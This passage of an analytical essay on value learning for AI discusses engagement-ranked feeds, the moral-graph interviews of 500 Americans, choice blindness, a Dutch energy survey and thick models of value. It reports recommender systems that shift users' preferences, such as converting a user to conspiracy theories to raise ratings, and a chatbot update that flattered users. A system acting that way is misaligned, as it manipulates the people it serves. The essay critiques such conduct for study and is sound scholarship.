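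But none of this shows that the companies were mistaken. A company that cared only about time on its site would choose the same feed as a well-meaning one that mistook that time for happiness. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected that money was behind the engagement ranking, but they had no inside knowledge. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research that provides better evidence. According to that research, engagement-based feeds keep users longer than chronological ones, and platforms often choose which changes to launch based on engagement.

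We can only tell a mistake from indifference by seeing what a company does once it knows that a change raises engagement but makes the product worse for people. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update roughly fits this case, and it suggests that the company was willing to give up some approval for a better product. The evidence is fairly weak, because the flattery quickly attracted public criticism, and a company that cared only about revenue might have withdrawn the update too.

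The choice may also be less stark than it looks. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention early evidence that moving anti-democratic posts down a feed had no measurable effect on engagement. Where that is true, a company can make the change without losing engagement, so greed is a poor explanation for why it hasn't.

### Systems that change what people want

The remaining explanation is the most troubling for value learning, because it means that the values a learner is trying to find aren't fixed. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If showing him none scores zero, converting him scores higher over three steps, because the ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Bob's ratings are all sincere, but a system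 that maximises them as he gives them will convert him whenever it can plan at least three steps ahead, even if nobody intends it to.

A system that evaluated everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned those preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would pull him back if he began to lose interest.

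Making the system optimise only one step ahead is a partial remedy. Such a recommender gains nothing by converting Bob, but it may serve him clickbait because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

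Carroll and colleagues use invented examples, and the feed studies don't show how often real systems behave like Bob's recommender. The Twitter audit compared two sets of tweets, and the curated feeds took an hour to build, so neither study followed people long enough to see their preferences change. A flattering chatbot can also get a thumbs-up from a user without changing what she wants from life.

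*Constructive Alignment* cites experiments that come closer to showing that feeds change people's values. In one, researchers altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their feeds, which shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. But with so many participants, even a tiny shift would be detectable, and a change in emotion is not a change in values. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This is better evidence that a platform can affect people's attitudes, though it doesn't show whether the ranking, the adverts or their friends were responsible.

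Surveys would not necessarily reveal this kind of influence. If a platform has misread Bob, he will say that he doesn't want what it shows him, and the gap between his clicks and his answers will reveal the mistake. But if the platform has changed what he wants, the two will agree. A company that measured success by how far the gap had closed would count this change as an improvement.

*Constructive Alignment* therefore proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. It also calls for people to endorse the change when they look back, but Bob the conspiracy theorist would happily endorse his, so the limit has to provide most of the protection. The limit depends on the baseline, and the paper acknowledges that the right baseline varies. For a teaching system, it might be what a pupil would come to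 care about with a human tutor. For someone who has used an engagement-based feed since she was twelve, it would have to be a guess about what she would care about if she hadn't.

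## Asking people for their reasons

Bob's survey answers can't show that a platform has changed what he wants, but asking him for the reasons behind them might help. With the sliders for re-ranking their own feeds, users could ask for more "caring" but couldn't say what they meant by it. Some researchers now ask people for their reasons directly and try to record them in a form a machine can use.

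### Interviewing 500 Americans

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested one such method on 500 Americans, who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. They start from Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluators, people who judge some desires as higher than others. On this view, values are the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants a place that is open and where they can talk intimately. Being open is only a means to having dinner there, but intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what she cares about in a friendship.

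To find such criteria, Klingefjord and colleagues ask what a person pays attention to when she chooses. They define a value as a set of things she tends to attend to together, where she considers attending to them part of living well. One word can then cover several values. A person who values honesty may watch for gaps in her evidence, for ways that others could misunderstand her, or for a feeling in her body that she doesn't mean what she is saying.

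This kind of question might work better with Huckleberry Finn than asking for his principles. If asked what he noticed in the canoe, he might mention Jim calling him his only friend. The method would probably still exclude this answer, because the person must also think that attending to such things is part of living well, and Huck thinks that doing so was weakness.

The study went like this:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. A Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
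2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If she answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule protects, when she had lived by it herself, or whom she admires for living by it.
3. The model wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. She could ask for changes.
4. The system merged cards that amounted to the same value.
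5. She read three short stories, each about a person who moves from one card to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority of participants said yes, the two cards were linked for that context.

Most people took about 15 minutes to complete the interview, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. The result, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph, had 85 cards and 100 links.

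### From discipline to curiosity

One card about parenting, "Inspiring Discipline", lists what ChatGPT should attend to: examples and role models of discipline, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. Another card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs that the interest is real, and chances to guide the user towards a passion.

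GPT-4 wrote a story to connect discipline and curiosity, for situations in which motivation is an issue. The narrator used to think discipline was the key to success, and forced himself to stick to routines until he was exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led him to read for hours without effort. He concluded that curiosity leads to the same growth in a more enjoyable and lasting way. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom, so the graph has a link from discipline to curiosity.

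One value is "wiser" than another here if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may make clear what mattered about the other, or balance it against something else that matters. Discipline and curiosity both aim at achievement, so one can replace the other. The graph has no link between "Igniting Curiosity" and a card about a healthy family environment, because a parent who moved from one to the other would have started to care about something different.

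To find the best card for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method behind Google's original ranking of web pages. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the judgement about A and B, which a count of votes for D would ignore. They hoped this would bring relevant experience to the top of the ranking. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one, and the most frequent card, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of these. As more judgements came in, this card rose in the PageRank order and fell slightly in the vote count. That is encouraging, but it is only one card, which about 13 people had produced.

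### What the approval does not prove

Of the participants surveyed after the process, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two exercises with 300 people each on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements, such as "The AI should be fun". The moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy. But people probably find fifteen minutes of patient questioning more satisfying than voting on short statements, so the interview may explain the higher scores more than the graph does.

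The paper also describes the 89 per cent in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own card beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs was in a fair position. In an appendix, 89 per cent is the share of participants with a "less wise" card who endorsed the wiser one over their own. A participant could easily accept that her card had lost a fair vote and still think the voters were wrong. Participants did not look through all 85 cards and approve the result under either description.

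One published transcript shows how summarising a person's reasons can lose detail. A woman begins by saying that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asks about her own life, she says that she once thought she was pregnant while at college and would have had an abortion, because she was mostly concerned about herself. Now she considers how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance. Her account is much more detailed than a ranking of two options. The chatbot then offers her a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs.

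She accepts the card on the condition that the user is a Christian, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replies that the card is specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. But a moral graph is meant to combine people's cards into a shared target. She repeats her condition, but the card still doesn't include it when the interview ends. The winning card in her part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", is even further from her view, because it directs ChatGPT to consider each person's own relationship with their faith.

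Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success, in which the interview got past an ideological slogan to the value underneath. The interview did uncover something, but it left out the woman's belief that Christianity alone is true, which looks more like an identity-structuring reason than a slogan. A developer may have good grounds for not building that belief into ChatGPT, but she didn't supply them.

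The links raise a similar worry, because GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Another story could describe a student who chased each new interest, finished nothing, and was grateful when a teacher taught her some discipline. Many readers would probably think she had become wiser too. If most people agreed with both stories, the direction of the link would depend on which one they read. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They point out that the graph had only one small cycle, in which the judgements led back to where they started, but cycles would be rare anyway if GPT-4 seldom wrote stories in both directions.

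Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants a mixture of cards, some written for the question the participant had chosen and some for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for their own question and 38.3 per cent of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards apply in new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are rather general, since advice written for a pregnant girl seemed just as suitable for a boy who won't do his homework. The system had also pre-selected cards that resembled the participant's own, which would tend to bring the two figures closer together.

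### Defending a choice one did not make

People sometimes also approve of reasons that were never theirs. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

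Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter including those they mentioned later. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found the same thing with moral opinions, which matter more to people than preferences between strangers' faces. Their paper survey secretly reversed some of the statements participants had just rated, so that their answers now expressed the opposite view. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many went on to argue coherently against what they had said a few minutes earlier.

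Zhi-Xuan replied to sceptics about reasons that a justification can be worth knowing even if it didn't cause the action. That reply doesn't help here, because these participants were justifying the option they had turned down, so an assistant that acted on their justifications would give them the wrong face or policy.

This makes the approval of the values cards harder to interpret. When the system merged similar cards, some participants received a card based on somebody else's interview, and 95 per cent of people said that their merged card represented them well. They may have shared the value, or people may tend to accept sympathetic descriptions of themselves, as readers of horoscopes do. An experimenter could test this by giving some participants a card from a person with quite different values and counting how many object.

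Some would. The Christian woman objected twice to a card that was nearly right, and a lifelong Quaker would presumably notice if a survey showed her endorsing a war. Choice blindness casts most doubt on reasons that people give once, quickly, about something they haven't considered before. Mara's explanation of her resolution is much better evidence if she gives the same one a month later, before anyone has shown her a summary of what she first said.

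### When choices and written reasons conflict

The interviews collected reasons but no real choices. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey that collected both. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked people what mattered to them in future energy policy. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as leaving matters to the market or storing energy for the rest of the country. They could also write a reason for each option they supported, and 876 gave at least one.

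Human readers had labelled these reasons with the values they expressed. Liscio and colleagues wanted to work out how each participant ranked the five most common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

To do this from the points alone, they first had to assume which values each option serves. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons given for that option mentioned it. A participant's score for a value is the total points they gave to the options that value is relevant to.

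Suppose a resident called Femke gives 70 points to storage and 30 to making the municipality a major energy supplier. She writes only one reason, which is that storage would let residents decide for themselves how to use their power. That reason expresses self-determination, but two other values rank above it when her points are added up. Liscio and colleagues propose favouring the written reason in such conflicts. They assume that the higher-ranked values she didn't mention weren't relevant to storage in her case, remove them from that option, and add up the points again.

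| Value | Score from points alone | Score after applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 30 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 30 | 30 |
| Leadership | 0 | 0 |

Self-determination moves from third place to first.

The rule is based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". On his account, someone who values privacy is disposed to treat a proposal's effects on her privacy as reasons when she decides about it. So if Femke chose by weighing her values, those values should appear in the reasons she gives.

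That seems right for people who deliberated, but the rule also treats silence as a sign that something didn't matter. Femke may have left out cost because she assumed that nobody wants to waste public money. People often don't state their most obvious reasons, and a box on a survey form does little to encourage them to.

Liscio and colleagues tested their methods by asking two evaluators to read participants' points and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the best method, which combined this rule with two others, matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as the points alone did.

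That figure may make the reasons look more useful than they are. The method based on points was easy to beat, because cost-effectiveness counted as relevant to all six options and so the method put it first or joint first for every participant, whatever she had chosen. The evaluators had also read the written reasons, so they were likely to agree with any method that used them. The two evaluators gave the same answer on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, with a kappa of 0.247. Liscio and colleagues say it would be better to ask the participants themselves.

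A conflict between a person's points and their reasons may mean that a language model misread the reasons, or that the person sincerely holds a value but doesn't vote for it. In either case, one proposal is for the system to ask people whether it has understood them, starting with those whose conflicts are largest. But in a simulation, this improved the estimates no faster than picking people at random. The method tended to pick people who had written very little, so their words gave almost no ranking to compare with their points.

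Even so, asking for reasons can help where ratings mislead. If a learner had asked the furniture movers why they were giving up a day at the lake, they would presumably have said they had promised. Mara might also explain on Wednesday that she drank on Tuesday because she'd had a long day, but she wouldn't want an assistant to treat that as a reason to order more wine.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

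A list of reasons doesn't show how a person gets from them to a decision. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, people build preferences out of thick concepts in three stages. Priya, for example, is choosing a care home for her father.

1. *Evaluate*. She judges each home separately for safety, dignity and how easily she could visit. These judgements can be complicated. To tell whether a nurse's action is helpful, for example, she has to work out what her father was trying to do and whether the action brought him closer to it.
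2. *Commensurate*. She weighs the separate judgements against each other as far as she can. Since her father often falls, she may decide that safety outweighs short journeys. She may also find that she can't rank two of the homes, as when two careers are on a par.
3. *Decide*. She picks a home that fits whatever ranking she has reached.

If her father's balance improved, an assistant that knew all this could expect her to give safety less weight, but it would have no reason to think her idea of dignity had changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a machine could in principle infer the concepts behind people's decisions from the decisions themselves, but that decisions alone may not provide enough information. They suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for words like "dignity" within a more structured model of how people reason.

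Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that nobody goes through all three stages every time they buy bread, but say that we can still make sense of a habit in the light of a person's values. Mara is a harder case for them, because behaviour in their model is supposed to satisfy, at least roughly, the preferences formed in the second stage. On Tuesday she judges that wine is relaxing and bad for her sleep, concludes that she should abstain, and then pours a glass. We can't tell from the three stages whether the weights she gave these considerations changed at seven o'clock or her decision didn't follow from those weights.

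### Standards for a role

Even if an assistant knew all of Priya's reasons, or Mara's, it would still need to know what to do with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

They would keep reward functions for some uses. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade quality against price, or time against comfort, and a single number can represent the result well enough. The raters who train chatbots also apply narrower criteria than their own preferences. If a developer asks how well an answer follows the instructions, the rater judges that, not whether the answer would make her life better. Problems arise when an assistant works for somebody over months or years, because her preferences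 will change and conflict, and some may be ones that nobody should help her satisfy.

Human professionals already work like this. If a customer wants twice the safe dose of a painkiller, a good pharmacist doesn't try to estimate how badly he wants it. In Mara's case, the agreed standard might be that an assistant reminds a user once of a recent resolution and then does as she asks. The assistant would have to remember what she said on Sunday, but it wouldn't need to work out whether she "truly" prefers to drink.

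This is an advantage, but people would have to agree on the standard. Doctors, wine merchants and people who enjoy a drink after work would probably argue for different ones, and whatever they settled on might suit Mara badly. Many attractive standards would also leave the original problem unsolved. For example, the assistant can't respect a user's deepest commitments until it has some idea of what they are.

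### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues call such proposals *thick models of value*. (This group includes Zhi-Xuan and the three researchers behind the moral graph, so this isn't independent support.) A thick model specifies how values are structured without specifying which values people should have, much as a grammar specifies how to form a sentence but not what to say.

They describe several ways to do this. A designer can restrict what counts as a value, as the values cards do. She can require that a value come from people's experience of real moral situations, or that a norm be one a community practises. She can ask whether the value or norm does something useful, such as helping people with different interests live together. Or she can require each new value to demonstrably improve on an older one.

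The last idea offers a way to judge Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories without relying on his endorsement of it. Edelman and colleagues would ask whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Bob will insist that it does, since his old newspapers never mentioned the conspiracy. We can check whether he is right about the facts, but it would be much harder to judge the change if the recommender had made him care less about his friends and more about his career.

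Edelman and colleagues also criticise the common practice of steering a language model with principles written in ordinary prose, which some developers call a constitution. They object mainly that unstructured text doesn't define how the principles relate to each other or what follows from them. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas and let her work out the answers herself. All of these are helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't favour any of them, so the model relies on patterns in its training data.

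Errors are hard to trace when a model's instructions are loose text. If the model gives harmful advice, the developer can't easily tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe", or combined them badly. If she adds "but be safe", it may start refusing every medical question. Loose text can also contain slogans. A person who contributes "family values" to a list of principles may be thinking of child welfare or may just be showing which side she is on.

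These are fair complaints, but a values card is text too. A language model still has to interpret "signs of genuine curiosity in the user", and it could misread this just as it misreads "helpful". The moral graph adds information about which card applies in a given situation and which card people judged wiser, which leaves less room for error but doesn't remove it. Edelman and colleagues also exempt laws from their criticism, although laws are written in prose, because legal systems have precedents and procedures for interpreting them. A developer could similarly add worked examples and rulings on hard cases to a constitution. Their argument is therefore stronger against principles that lack such guidance than against written principles in general.

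Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations". Their main worked example is the moral graph, but Klingefjord and colleagues had not taken the final step of training a model on it, and didn't yet know whether people would prefer such a model. They published a sample conversation between one of themselves and a version of GPT-4 instructed to look up suitable cards and answer accordingly. A model could recite "Igniting Curiosity" and still lecture a bored child about his routine, so its developers would have to check how it behaved.
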